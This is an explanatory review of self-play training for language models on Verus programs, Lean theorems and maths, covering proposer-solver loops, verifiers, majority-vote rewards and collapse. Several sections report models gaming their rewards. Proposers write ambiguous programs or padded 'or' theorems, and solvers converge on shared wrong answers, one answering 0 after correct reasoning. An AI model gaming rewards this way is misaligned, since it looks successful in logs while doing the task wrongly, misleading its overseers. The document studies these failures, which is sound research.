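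Verus is sound, meaning it never accepts a program that breaks its specification, as long as Verus and the tools it relies on work correctly. But it is not complete, meaning it rejects some correct programs, often because they lack a loop invariant, a note stating what remains true on each pass through a loop. No general-purpose checker for a language as expressive as Rust can be both sound and complete. Under GRPO, a correct program that Verus rejected would count as a mistake, and the model would become less likely to write it again. Wilf and colleagues therefore train the solver only on accepted programs.

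In each round, the solver makes ten attempts at every specification collected so far. PSV uses the solve rates to sort them into four classes:

| Class | Solve rate |
|---|---|
| Easy | 80% or more |
| Medium | 20% to just under 80% |
| Hard | Above 0 but under 20% |
| Impossible | 0 |

The proposer's prompt contains three labelled examples from each of the four classes. The proposer then writes new specifications, with a target of equal numbers in each class. Its weights never change, so it adapts only through those examples.

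The main run started from 274 specifications that came from human-written problems, used no human-written solutions for training, and took about 24 hours on eight GPUs. Wilf and colleagues then tested the model, which started as Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, on Verus versions of two programming benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval. It solved 25.3% of MBPP and 16.2% of HumanEval on a single attempt. Expert iteration on only the original specifications reached 11.0% on each.

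The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 9.6 times, comes from a different set-up in which the model practised on the test specifications but not their solutions. In that set-up, PSV scored 36.8% on MBPP and expert iteration scored 3.8%. But AlphaVerus, an earlier system that uses prompting without training, scored 6.5%, so expert iteration was an unusually weak baseline here.

#### More questions and more rounds

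When the model practised on the same specifications it was tested on, it kept improving as the proposer wrote more questions per round. Its single-attempt score on Dafny2Verus, the set of 274 starting specifications, rose from 59.5% to 74.3% as the questions increased from 4,000 to 32,000. On MBPP it rose from 22.3% to 44.3% between 1,000 and 32,000 questions, although that run started from only 78 specifications. Both gains are between four and five points per doubling of the number of questions. Gains on unseen tests were less consistent. When the model practised on Dafny2Verus, increasing the questions from 4,000 to 32,000 raised its MBPP score from 21.8% to 32.0% but left its HumanEval score at about 14%.

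Spreading the questions over several rounds made even more difference. On Dafny2Verus, the solver scored 28.0% with 4,000 questions in one round and 42.3% with 1,000 questions spread over five rounds. This fits the idea behind self-play, since new questions can build on what the solver has just learned. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the solver tries the whole collection again in every round, and five rounds therefore use more computing per question.

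#### What happens without each part

Wilf and colleagues also removed parts of PSV one at a time. The overall average covers three tests, each scored with one, five and ten attempts per problem.

| Version | Dafny2Verus, one attempt | MBPP, one attempt | HumanEval, one attempt | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PSV | 65.6 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 43.3 |
| No difficulty labels in the prompt | 60.2 | 23.0 | 13.8 | 40.9 |
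| The same examples in every prompt | 55.0 | 20.3 | 14.3 | 38.7 |
| No check on solutions | 31.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 | 27.9 |

The verifier mattered most. Without it, the solver trained on all of its own answers, right or wrong. It then did about as well on MBPP as expert iteration with no new questions, and worse on HumanEval.

Varied examples mattered more than difficulty labels. The proposer wrote about two and a half times as many distinct questions when each prompt contained fresh examples. The labels controlled difficulty only loosely. The average solve rate was 55% for questions meant to be easy and 36% for those meant to be hard, with a wide spread in both groups. Asking only for hard questions lowered the overall average slightly, to 41.7%.

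### When does the set of provable theorems keep growing?

Chen and Li present what they believe is the first theoretical analysis of self-play for theorem proving. They treat all theorems as points in an infinite network. Two theorems are neighbours if every solver of a given type, such as all models with a certain architecture, has nearly the same chance of proving either one. In each round, the proposer picks a random neighbour of each theorem it draws from the current training set. The solver tries to prove these new theorems, the system discards those the solver proves too rarely, and a new solver trains on the rest.

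The main result depends on how well connected the network is. Take any finite set of theorems and count the links from each theorem to its neighbours. Some lead to other theorems in the set, and some lead out of it. The network is well connected if the share leading out is always at least 1/κ, for some fixed number κ. Let ε be the share of its training theorems that the solver still can't prove reliably. Then, with high probability, the number of theorems that the solver can prove after t rounds is at least

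N(t) ≥ C · ((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t)

where C depends on the starting set. The bound grows exponentially if ε is smaller than 1/(2κ²).

The proof is easiest to follow when every theorem has the same number of neighbours. It bounds the chance that two random draws from the training set give the same theorem. Each random step spreads the set out and multiplies this chance by at most (1 − 1/(2κ²))². Discarding the failures narrows the set, which can raise the chance by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ε)². If the product of these two bounds is less than 1, repeats become exponentially rare. A set with few repeats must contain many different theorems, and the solver can prove most of them.

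Suppose each theorem has three neighbours and the network branches like a tree. Then more than a third of the links from any finite set of theorems lead outside it, so κ = 3 and ε must be below 1/18, or 5.6%. If the solver fails on 1% of its training theorems, the guaranteed number grows by about 10% per round and doubles every seven or eight rounds. At a 5% failure rate, it grows by only 1.2% per round, and above 5.6% the result guarantees nothing.

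The guarantee also fails if the theorems form a line. A stretch of a thousand neighbouring theorems has only two links leading out, so the solver can add at most one theorem at each end per round. Chen and Li's own example of a theorem network has the same weakness because its problems form a ring. Each problem is to find the power to which a fixed number g must be raised to give a particular result. Multiplying the result by g gives a neighbouring problem whose answer is 1 higher, so the two are about equally hard.

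Real systems meet the assumptions only in part:

| Assumption | What real systems have |
|---|---|
| A starting supply of theorems with known proofs | STP has one, from Mathlib and LeanWorkbook |
| After training, the solver can reliably prove all but a small share of its training theorems | No guarantee |
| Any solver of the same type is about equally likely to prove two neighbouring theorems | True by definition in the theory, but hard to ensure in practice |
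| A procedure can list the neighbours of any theorem | A language model that samples related statements, some of them false |
| The network is infinite and well connected | Unknown |

Together, the assumptions about neighbours are demanding, because small changes to a statement can make it far harder to prove. The claim that x⁴ + y⁴ = z⁴ has no solution in positive whole numbers has a textbook proof. Replacing the 4 with "any n above 2" gives Fermat's last theorem, which took more than 350 years to prove. The procedure that lists neighbours would have to leave out such cases without knowing how hard they are. STP's proposer is much less precise. Dong and Ma report that the solver proved at least 47% of the proposer's conjectures, whereas the theory requires nearly all proposed steps to succeed.

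STP also stays close to its starting points in the network, since it writes each conjecture from a theorem in the original dataset. PSV is closer to the theory because it can use its own earlier specifications as examples for new ones. Exponential growth must also eventually end in any real system, because a model that reads and writes a limited amount of text can prove only finitely many theorems.

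Chen and Li acknowledge two further simplifications. Unlike STP's proposer, theirs doesn't adapt to what is difficult for the current solver. It also starts from one theorem at a time, so it can't combine "X implies Y" with "Y implies Z" to conjecture that X implies Z.

A growing count of proved theorems could still consist of trivial variations, as Minimo's did. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few steps of those the solver can prove, and this count is higher when the solver's knowledge is spread across different areas. They design a proposer that looks a few steps ahead and favours neighbours that lead to different parts of the network. This helps most when theorems form dense clusters with few links between them. If each theorem has 999 neighbours in its own cluster and 4 in others, a random step leaves the cluster 0.4% of the time, compared with about 80% for a step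 chosen by the new proposer. They prove this only for a very regular type of network, and have not tried the method on a trained model.

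## What happens when the checks are weakened or replaced by agreement?

AZR and the Lean systems use a program outside the model to decide which answers are right. Maths questions in ordinary English usually have no such program, because somebody first has to work out the answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead used the solver's own most common answer as the label. Its main model's test scores rose for three rounds and fell in the fourth, while the labels became less accurate in every round.

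### A vote in place of an answer key

R-Zero starts with two copies of the same base model and trains them in turn, keeping one fixed while the other learns. The proposer writes competition-style maths questions. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If p̂ is the share of attempts that give this answer, the proposer's reward is:

r = max(0, 1 − 2·|p̂ − ½| − c/B)

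B is the number of questions in the batch, and c is the number with similar wording, including the question itself. Before the last term is subtracted, the reward is 1 when half the attempts agree and 0 when they all do. The last term discourages repetition, so in a batch of 100, a question in a group of 25 near-copies loses 0.25.

The reward resembles p(1 − p), but it uses p̂, which measures agreement among attempts rather than correctness. If a question leaves out a condition, and half the attempts assume one thing and half another, the question earns the highest reward even though it has no right answer.

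After five updates, the proposer writes 8,000 questions. The task filter keeps those where three to seven of the ten answers agree, and the solver trains on them for 15 steps, receiving a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. The filter removes some badly posed questions, because these tend to produce scattered answers, but it can't detect when seven matching answers are wrong.

Huang and colleagues also tried a version with one set of weights for both roles, as in AZR. The table shows each version's average score over seven maths tests and its percentage of correct labels, for Qwen3-4B-Base.

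| Round | Maths, two models | Correct labels, two models | Maths, shared weights | Correct labels, shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0 | 47.3 | 63.4 |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2 | 47.0 | 46.6 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8 | 45.6 | 32.6 |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2 | 43.9 | 33.8 |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and an untrained proposer would have produced about two points of it. The version with shared weights peaked after one round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

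The measured label accuracy depends on which AI model judges the labels. Gemini judged the two-model labels in the table. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o on another sample of 200 questions per round, label accuracy fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. The level of accuracy is therefore uncertain, but it fell with both judges. One reason is that the questions got harder. The solver from round 1 answered 59% of round 1 questions correctly but only 47% of round 3 questions.

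Worse labels don't fully explain the later decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model started to get worse after the first round, when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when fewer than half of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suggest that training the model only on its own output also made its answers less varied or amplified its biases.

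The other main result in the *R-Zero* abstract is a gain of 7.54 points in "general-domain" reasoning, but figures on the project page show that this average includes the maths score. On the three general tests alone, the average rose by 4.8 points, from 26.3 to 31.2, according to a later table in the paper. The model therefore still improved on subjects the proposer was never asked to write about.

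### When every attempt makes the same mistake

An agreement reward can push a model away from the right answer. In the earlier AZR sum program, the right output is 13, but a careless solver answers 16. Suppose the solver makes 16 attempts, and each attempt's reward is the share of all 16 that gave the same answer. The table compares the GRPO advantages under this reward with those when Python checks the answers.

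| Group | Answer | Agreement reward | Advantage under agreement | Advantage under Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 16, ten times | 0.63 | +0.73 | −0.67 |
| Mixed | 13, five times | 0.31 | −0.99 | +1.48 |
| Mixed | 8, once | 0.06 | −2.38 | −0.67 |
| Nearly unanimous | 16, fifteen times | 0.94 | +0.26 | −0.26 |
| Nearly unanimous | 13, once | 0.06 | −3.87 | +3.87 |
| Unanimous | 16, sixteen times | 1 | 0 | 0 |

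In the nearly unanimous group, Python's check strongly reinforces the single right answer. The agreement reward gives exactly the opposite update, suppressing that answer. Once all 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, each earns the maximum agreement reward. The gradient is then zero, so training on this problem can no longer correct the mistake.

If a model gives the same wrong answer 16 times, neither a Python check nor an agreement reward provides a gradient. The Python check would show a solve rate of 0, but the agreement reward averages 1, so the training log looks like a success. R-Zero's filter removes questions with unanimous answers at the start of a round, but it keeps a question where seven of ten answers share the same mistake, and the solver then trains on that mistake.

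### Keeping the filter without the answers

In AZR, Python rejects faulty problems and marks answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested what happens when either check is missing. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for up to 700 steps, using the same weights to propose and solve problems. The solver had to predict what a Python program would print.

A repeat of the experiment used a small language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, MAX(ADD(x, 2), y) gives 5 when x = 3 and y = 4. Every valid expression gives exactly one whole number for given values of x and y. The base model had not seen the language in pretraining.

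The experiments vary three things:

- **The task filter.** When it is on, a Python program must run and give the same output twice, much as in AZR. When it is off, any proposal that the system can parse enters training.
- **The solver's reward.** It either compares the answer with the program's true output or uses the share of 16 attempts that agree.
- **The proposer's reward.** It is 1 minus the solve rate over eight attempts. The system calculates the solve rate from either the true output or the output that the proposer claimed.

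The table gives the percentage of test problems each trained model got right.

| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | Before training | 14 | 53 |
| True output | True output | On | 71 | 61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 67 | 63 |
| Proposer's claim | Agreement | On | 67 | 60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.2 | 50 |
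| Proposer's claim | True output | Off | 0.6 | 58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.2 | 38 |
| Proposer's claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7 | 18 |

With the filter on, the solver did almost as well when rewarded for agreement as when rewarded for matching the true answers. In the third run, neither role's reward used Python's output, and accuracy still rose from 14% to 67%. But Python still ran every program, and the result determined whether the program could enter training, so these runs had an outside check on the problems but not on the answers.

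The results for the small language are weaker evidence that the model learned. Its test has 150 problems, so a score near 53% has a standard error of about four points, and the gains with the filter are only seven to ten points. The drops to 38% and 18%, however, are too large to be sampling error.

#### Two routes to collapse

When the solver was rewarded for agreement and the filter was off, it settled on shared wrong answers. Within about 200 steps, the Python runs had an agreement reward close to 1 and a true accuracy close to 0. The same kind of collapse happened in the small language, so ambiguous programs can't be the only cause.

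The Python runs that rewarded true outputs failed differently. Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output isn't fixed, such as one that prints a set of words in an order that can change between runs. These programs raise the proposer's reward because they make the solver fail more often. Under the formula as Pu and colleagues print it, a problem that nobody solves gets the full reward of 1, whereas AZR would give it 0. Programs in the small language can't be ambiguous, and the solvers trained on it with true rewards stayed close to their starting score.

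Ambiguous programs explain why the solver would stop learning, but not why its accuracy fell from 14% to below 1%. An uninformative reward would have left accuracy roughly unchanged, so something must have pushed the model away from right answers. The proposer's updates to the shared weights may have done this, but the paper doesn't identify the cause.

Giving the proposer access to true outputs made training on agreement collapse faster, which Pu and colleagues call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. Their explanation is that such a proposer writes clean, well-structured programs, and all 16 of the solver's attempts can easily settle on one answer to a clean program. The solver's reward doesn't require that answer to be right, and the proposer's access to true outputs affects only which problems it writes.

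The difference in speed may be real, but it rests on one pair of Python runs, and the explanation for it is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Pu and colleagues say that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous problems, which seems to predict the opposite. In the small language, the run whose proposer used true outputs also ended with the higher accuracy, 38% against 18%.

### Agreement on problems that people wrote

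Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough to keep self-play stable with any of the rewards they tried. Experiments on human-written maths problems suggest that this may not hold in longer runs. Training on agreement collapsed in those experiments even though nearly all the problems had one definite answer, which is what the filter is meant to ensure.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to match the majority answer among its own 32 attempts at each problem, without using the recorded solutions. When trained on two of three problem collections, it did about as well on new competition problems as a model trained on the true answers. On the third, DAPO, which has about 17,400 problems, it kept pace at first but peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then declined. The agreement reward jumped just as test accuracy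 collapsed. By then the model was writing nearly random text, followed by the same final answer to every question.

Sometimes the model keeps reasoning correctly and only its final answers get worse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model after 846 steps of training on science questions with majority-vote rewards. The model correctly worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Because all its attempts ended with the same answer, each received full reward.

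He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall across five rewards that a model can calculate from its own output, some based on agreement and others on confidence. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding average certainty per word led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Agreement was among the slowest to degrade, but even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

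Their theory shows why more training doesn't correct an early mistake. Let p be the probability that the model gives the answer that won the vote. Suppose training could run until it reached the best policy for that vote, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model. It would multiply the odds of the winning answer by a fixed factor:

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

In practice, a training step raises the probability of the model's most likely answer only part of the way to 1. If each step doubled the odds, an answer with a probability of 40% would rise to 57% after one step, 73% after two and 96% after five. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same limit of 1.

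He and colleagues assume that the same answer keeps winning the vote, an assumption they checked in their experiments. They also trained a 1.7B model separately on each of 25 maths problems, using a related reward for confidence. In 22 cases, the training only made the model surer of its first answer, right or wrong. In another test, training on problems where the model mostly reinforced wrong answers still helped it get two other problems right that it had previously got wrong. This may be why R-Zero's scores could keep rising while about half its labels were wrong.

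Both groups suggest workarounds. Shafayat and colleagues stop training when accuracy starts to fall on a small set of problems with known answers. This works, but it reintroduces some labelled data. Small training sets avoided collapse in experiments by He and colleagues, which suits a model adapting to one test but not a self-play system meant to run on an endless supply of new problems. *RESTRAIN* (2025) weights labels according to the votes, and training collapsed quickly without this weighting.

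Pu and colleagues' filtered runs lasted at most 700 steps, so they may have ended before a similar decline could begin. Alternatively, predicting a short program's output may be easy enough that the majority is usually right. Their results show that a filter can make an agreement reward work for several hundred steps, but not that training would remain stable in longer runs.

### Taking the vote from a different model

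A model's repeated attempts often share a mistake because they come from the same weights. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) trains two models at once and rewards each for matching the other's majority answer. The models share no weights and usually come from different families, such as Qwen and Llama. If Qwen wrongly answers 16 every time but most of Llama's answers are 13, Qwen receives no reward.

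Their theory treats each problem as having one right answer and one wrong one. Let p_A and p_B be the two models' starting chances of being right. A model that learns from its own vote ends up always right if it starts above one half and always wrong if it starts below. With two equally fast learners that reward each other, both end up right if

p_A + p_B > 1

and both end up wrong if the sum is below 1. Yang and colleagues give the example of two models that are right 90% of the time on different halves of the problems and 20% of the time on the rest. Learning alone, each would end up right on half the problems. Together they would end up right on all of them, because 0.9 + 0.2 is more than 1.

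The same rule can also lead a stronger model to the wrong answer. If one model starts at 0.6 and the other at 0.3, the sum is 0.9 and both end up wrong, although the stronger one would have reached the right answer alone. The model whose starting chance is further from one half determines the outcome for both. Co-RL therefore helps when models are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and can do harm when the reverse is true.

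Both models practised on problems from MATH, but one saw reworded versions. Co-RL raised each model's average score over seven tests in maths, code and science by 3.0 to 7.9 points. Across four models, the average was 49.8 with Co-RL and 47.9 when each model trained on its own votes. The gap was much larger late in training. On MATH500, two of the Co-RL models finished about 22 points ahead of the versions trained on their own votes, which had collapsed by then.

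Average scores were higher when the two models agreed less. At the end of training, two copies of one model agreed on 80% of majority answers, two models from different families on 68%, and two such models with reworded questions on 60%. Co-RL also beat training on true answers for all four models, by 0.4 to 1.9 points. Votes can't be more accurate than the true answers, so this small lead must come from something else, such as the reworded questions or chance.

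Co-RL isn't self-play, since people wrote all the problems. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) applies a related idea to R-Zero by rewarding the proposer when several versions of the solver disagree. But the label is still the majority answer of the whole group, so a mistake that most versions share would become the label.

### How many faulty problems can get through?

Real filters usually catch some faulty programs and miss others, so Pu and colleagues let some faulty programs into training at random. They used the set-up in which the solver is rewarded for agreement and the proposer's reward relies on its own claims. The leak rate is the chance that a faulty program gets past the filter. The share of training problems that are faulty also depends on how many faulty programs the proposer writes, so a leak rate of 20% doesn't mean that 20% of the problems are faulty.

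They tracked two test scores. One covers only output prediction, the task used in training, and the other averages a mix of problems, including easier and less closely related ones. The figures are percentages from late in training.

| Leak rate | Predicting outputs | Mixed average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.4 | 61.9 |
| 20% | 65.1 | Above its starting level |
| 40% | 0.4 | 32.9 (started at 31.3) |
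| 70% | Collapsed | 30.5 (started at 31.6) |

Between leak rates of 20% and 40%, the model lost almost all of the trained skill. The mixed average at 40% doesn't reveal this loss on its own, because it was still slightly higher than before training. The loss is visible in comparison with the run at zero leak, where the mixed average was nearly twice as high.

The training data shows the problem before test accuracy does. With a leak rate of only 5%, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44, though test accuracy barely changed. But measuring that gap requires true answers, which a system that actually depends on agreement wouldn't have.

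The strict filter also has a drawback, which is that it eventually lets through very few new problems. Late in the run with no leak, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered training. When both rewards used true outputs, the solver improved quickly for 160 steps while new problems kept arriving. It then improved more slowly as it practised on old ones, and stopped improving at about step 440.

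Loosening the filter, up to a leak rate of 20%, did not raise the share of proposals that entered training, so Pu and colleagues think most proposals failed because their difficulty no longer suited the solver. They also trained with a strict filter for 150 steps and then with a 5% leak. At step 450, accuracy was 42%, compared with 67% without the leak. This is odd, because a 5% leak from the start had lowered accuracy by less than one point. Chance differences between runs may explain part of this discrepancy, in which case the exact leak rate at which training collapses is also uncertain.

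### Why might a loop magnify errors?

Training on a fixed set of problems tolerates many wrong marks. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study a verifier that accepts a share TPR of right answers and a share FPR of wrong ones. These letters stand for the true and false positive rates, and the difference between them is known as Youden's index:

J = TPR − FPR

A right answer earns TPR on average and a wrong answer earns FPR, so J is also the average difference in reward between them. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, which makes the average difference in advantage J/σ. If J is positive, training makes right answers more likely, and verifier errors only slow this down. For example, a test suite that accepts 90% of right programs and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.6 and should still lead to the same final accuracy as a perfect one, given enough time. If J is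 negative, training makes the model worse. In experiments with Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) measured the effect by training Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems and sometimes reversing every test result for a whole group of attempts. At noise rates up to 20%, the model's average test reward late in training was within one point of the clean run's 0.890, and at 30% it was two points below the clean run. The best single-attempt score was 81.6% at 15% noise, against 81.4% without noise. Performance dropped substantially at noise rates of 40% and above. The uncertainty is larger than the small differences at lower noise rates, though, and the true loss at 20% noise could be nearly three points.

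Reversing a whole group is a mild form of noise. It changes the group's advantages from A to −A, so if it happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p)·A. At 20% noise, the update still points in the right direction on average, at 60% of its normal strength. Reversing single test results or single attempts at a 10% rate seemed to do more harm, though there were only one or two runs of each.

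The noise also changed each time the model was given a problem, so no mistake was consistently rewarded. Real verifiers often repeat the same mistakes. When Plesner and colleagues used a language model with 4 billion parameters to judge the code, the best test reward was 0.704, compared with 0.900 for real tests and 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter judge.

Rad and colleagues' index, J, also helps explain agreement rewards, such as those that accept answers by majority vote. When the majority is right, the vote accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, so J = 1. When the majority is wrong, the vote rejects every right answer and accepts some wrong ones, so J is negative. Training on these mistakes therefore makes the model worse at each problem where they occur, unlike training with random noise at a moderate rate.

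Pu and colleagues apply the index to their filter instead. The filter accepts all valid programs and a share of invalid ones equal to the leak rate, so J stays above zero for any leak rate below 100%. Since training collapsed at a 40% leak rate, they conclude that self-play needs a much higher J than training on fixed problems. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Rad and colleagues' result is about marking answers, whereas the filter selects problems. In the leak experiment, no verifier marked the solver's answers.

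There is still good reason to expect errors to grow in self-play. If 5% of the problems in a fixed collection are faulty, that share stays the same however long training lasts. In self-play, the proposer gets a higher reward for problems the solver gets wrong, which favours faulty problems because they are hard to get right. If the share started at 5% and each update raised the odds of writing a faulty problem by 20%, it would reach 25% after ten updates and 67% after twenty. The faulty problems that enter training can also serve as examples for new ones.

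Measuring this effect would require adding faulty problems at the same rate to a fixed collection and to a self-play run, with the same rewards in both. Pu and colleagues didn't make that comparison. Their evidence also comes from a single 4-billion-parameter model, and they reported no repeat runs. A larger model might tolerate more errors, as R-Zero's larger models did for a few rounds, or it might find highly rewarded faulty problems sooner.

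## Why do long runs stop improving even with a sound verifier?

Self-play in Lean levels off even though Lean never accepts a wrong proof. A theorem can be true, provable and suitably difficult without helping the solver to prove anything else. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues at Stanford University ran self-play for more than 200 rounds to find out why progress stops. In some runs, the proposer drifted towards long, artificial statements. In another, the solver became so repetitive that the proposer had almost no reward to learn from. Neither failure was caused by faulty problems, unlike the collapse that Pu and colleagues saw when they removed the task filter.

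Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS) adds a third role called the Guide. The Guide is a language model that scores each proposed theorem for relevance and clarity.

### A fixed list of hard theorems

Bailey and colleagues chose 3,323 Lean theorems as targets and counted how many the solver had proved at least once during training. The targets come from a large collection of maths problems that a model had translated into Lean. They removed theorems that existing provers proved easily and any whose negation a prover could prove. They then took a random 5,000 of the rest and removed those that GPT-5 mini classified as unprovable. Some unprovable targets may remain, so the best achievable score could be below 100%.

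The solver, the proposer and the Guide all start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning in Lean. Each round has four steps:

1. For every target that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes one simpler theorem that should help with it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
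3. The solver trains on its accepted proofs, but only for theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts.
4. The proposer trains on a reward for each new theorem.

STP's proposer started from theorems that the solver had already proved, whereas SGS starts from the ones it can't prove.

The proposer's reward is a product of two scores:

R = R_solve · R_guide

R_solve is AZR's proposer reward (1 minus the solve rate, or 0 if the solver never succeeds), except that it is also 0 for the 30% of theorems with the highest solve rates in that round. The Guide gives the theorem three marks, which a fixed formula combines:

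R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5, and complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 sets the whole score to 0.

Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, and the Guide scores it 4 for relevance, 0 for complexity and 0 for redundancy. Its reward is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. The system then rescales this reward along with the others in that round. An equally difficult theorem receives no reward if its conclusion joins several unrelated claims with "or".

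### Valid theorems that teach nothing

Without the Guide, the proposer learned to write that kind of theorem. After about four million generations (the researchers' measure of compute), it began to produce many more theorems suitable for training. But over 80% of its conclusions now contained "or", compared with under 10% of the targets, and its average conclusion was nearly ten times as long as a target's.

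A small invented example shows why "or" is so convenient for the proposer:

```lean
theorem pointless (x : ℝ) : x^2 = 7 ∨ x < -3 ∨ x + 1 > x := by
  right; right; linarith
```

The symbol ∨ means "or". The first two claims are false for most values of x, but the third is always true. Proving any one claim proves the whole theorem, so the solver only has to find the one that works. A proposer can keep the solve rate where the reward is high by adding more claims to make the search harder, or including an obvious one to make it easier. The proof is valid and Lean accepts it, but the solver has mainly practised searching a list for a claim it can prove.

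In one published example, the target is about the side lengths of a triangle. By round 195, the full system was proposing a related theorem that assumed an order for the sides, which is one of the cases needed to prove the target. The version without the Guide wrote a convoluted set of alternatives for the same target.

The version without the Guide gave the solver far more solvable theorems in each round, but the solver had proved fewer targets at every point in training. Anyone tracking only how many proposed problems passed the filter would therefore have seen improvement while the problems were getting worse.

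Chen and Li cite the same drift towards artificially complex theorems as the reason for their diversity measure.

### When every attempt is the same

Training can also stall when the solver's entropy falls. Entropy measures how widely the solver spreads probability over possible next pieces of text. It is 1 bit when two options are equally likely and 0.08 bits when the odds are 99 to 1. Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy because it makes successful answers more likely and the alternatives less likely.

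Suppose there are two ways to attack a theorem, and only one works. If a solver is equally likely to pick either, eight attempts will include both successes and failures 99% of the time. If training makes it pick one of them 99% of the time, all eight attempts will use the same approach 92% of the time. The solve rate is then usually 0 or 1, and R_solve is 0 in both cases. Because the Guide's score is multiplied by R_solve, the product is also 0, however high the Guide's score is.

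Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, which compares attempts within a group as GRPO does. The solver's entropy fell rapidly, solve rates clustered at 0 and 1, and the proposer stopped learning. The projected final result was essentially the same as for CISPO without a proposer.

Entropy stayed stable in the main SGS run, where the solver trained only on accepted proofs of theorems it solved in at most half of its attempts. Leaving out easier theorems probably helps, since they mostly reinforce what the solver already does. The supply of new theorems also seems to help, because entropy did fall under the same training rule without a proposer, though more slowly than with CISPO. The researchers suggest that an entropy bonus, or a penalty for moving away from the base model, could make CISPO usable in self-play, but they didn't test either.

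### How much does each part add?

Training never reaches its limit, so Bailey and colleagues estimate the limit by fitting a curve. If C is the number of generations, R₀ the starting share of proved targets and A the share that the curve approaches, the fitted share is:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

At C = C_mid, the solver has made half its eventual progress. B sets how sharply the curve rises. The fit leaves out the first 100,000 generations, when progress is unusually fast.

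| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full SGS | A = 67.1%, which is 7% above the best reinforcement learning run |
| No Guide | A = 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Below the version with no Guide, but above reinforcement learning |
| Proposals not tied to unsolved targets, and no Guide | No better than reinforcement learning |
| Best reinforcement learning run, with no proposer | Proved 1,977 targets (59.5%) in 4 million generations |

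Most of the gain came from showing the proposer an unsolved target. The last self-play version in the table had neither a target nor a Guide, so the fair comparison is with the "No Guide" run, which had a target and did much better. Without a target, the proposer wrote plenty of difficult theorems, but they didn't help the solver prove the ones on the list.

The frozen proposer's theorems suited the solver at first, but the solver soon mastered the kinds the proposer could write, leaving fewer and fewer useful theorems to train on. AlphaProof's fixed variant writer has the same drawback, although AlphaProof applies the writer to one target at a time.

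The Guide's contribution is less certain. The gap is 1.6 percentage points, or about 53 theorems. When the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the fitted limit A varied with a standard deviation of 1.1%, and dropping the last 30% of the data lowered it by 1.6%. Neither check measures how much the result would change if the whole run were repeated. The Guide's lead throughout training is better evidence than the fitted limits, but it comes from one run of each version.

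Repeating such runs takes a lot of compute. *CompassPlay* adapted the SGS code and used the same targets, and 150 rounds with a plain difficulty reward took 4,652 GPU-hours.

SGS also proved almost 10%, or about 130, of the 1,346 targets that the best ordinary reinforcement learning run never proved. This slightly overstates SGS's advantage, because SGS had 8 million generations and the other run had 4 million. The 1,346 targets are also just those that a single run failed to prove, and a second reinforcement learning run would probably have proved some of them by luck.

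Another analysis covered the last 300 targets that SGS proved. As the solver got closer to proving a target, more of the theorems written for that target were suitable for training. We would expect this if the theorems were stepping stones. But the solver and the proposer were both improving over the same period, so the same trend could appear even if the theorems didn't help the solver prove the target.

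### Does a 7B model beat a 671B model?

After SGS training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, which is from the same family and has 96 times as many parameters. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* reports this as its main result, which also appears in the introduction to its code repository.

The larger model had four attempts at each target. By round 200, the smaller one had made 1,600 and had trained on its successes along the way. Its score counts every target it had ever proved, even if the final model could no longer prove it.

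The small model needed 6.3 million generations in total to surpass the large one, roughly 470 times as many as the large model's 13,300 or so. Even if each attempt by the large model took 96 times as much computing, the small model would have used about five times as much overall, not counting its training.

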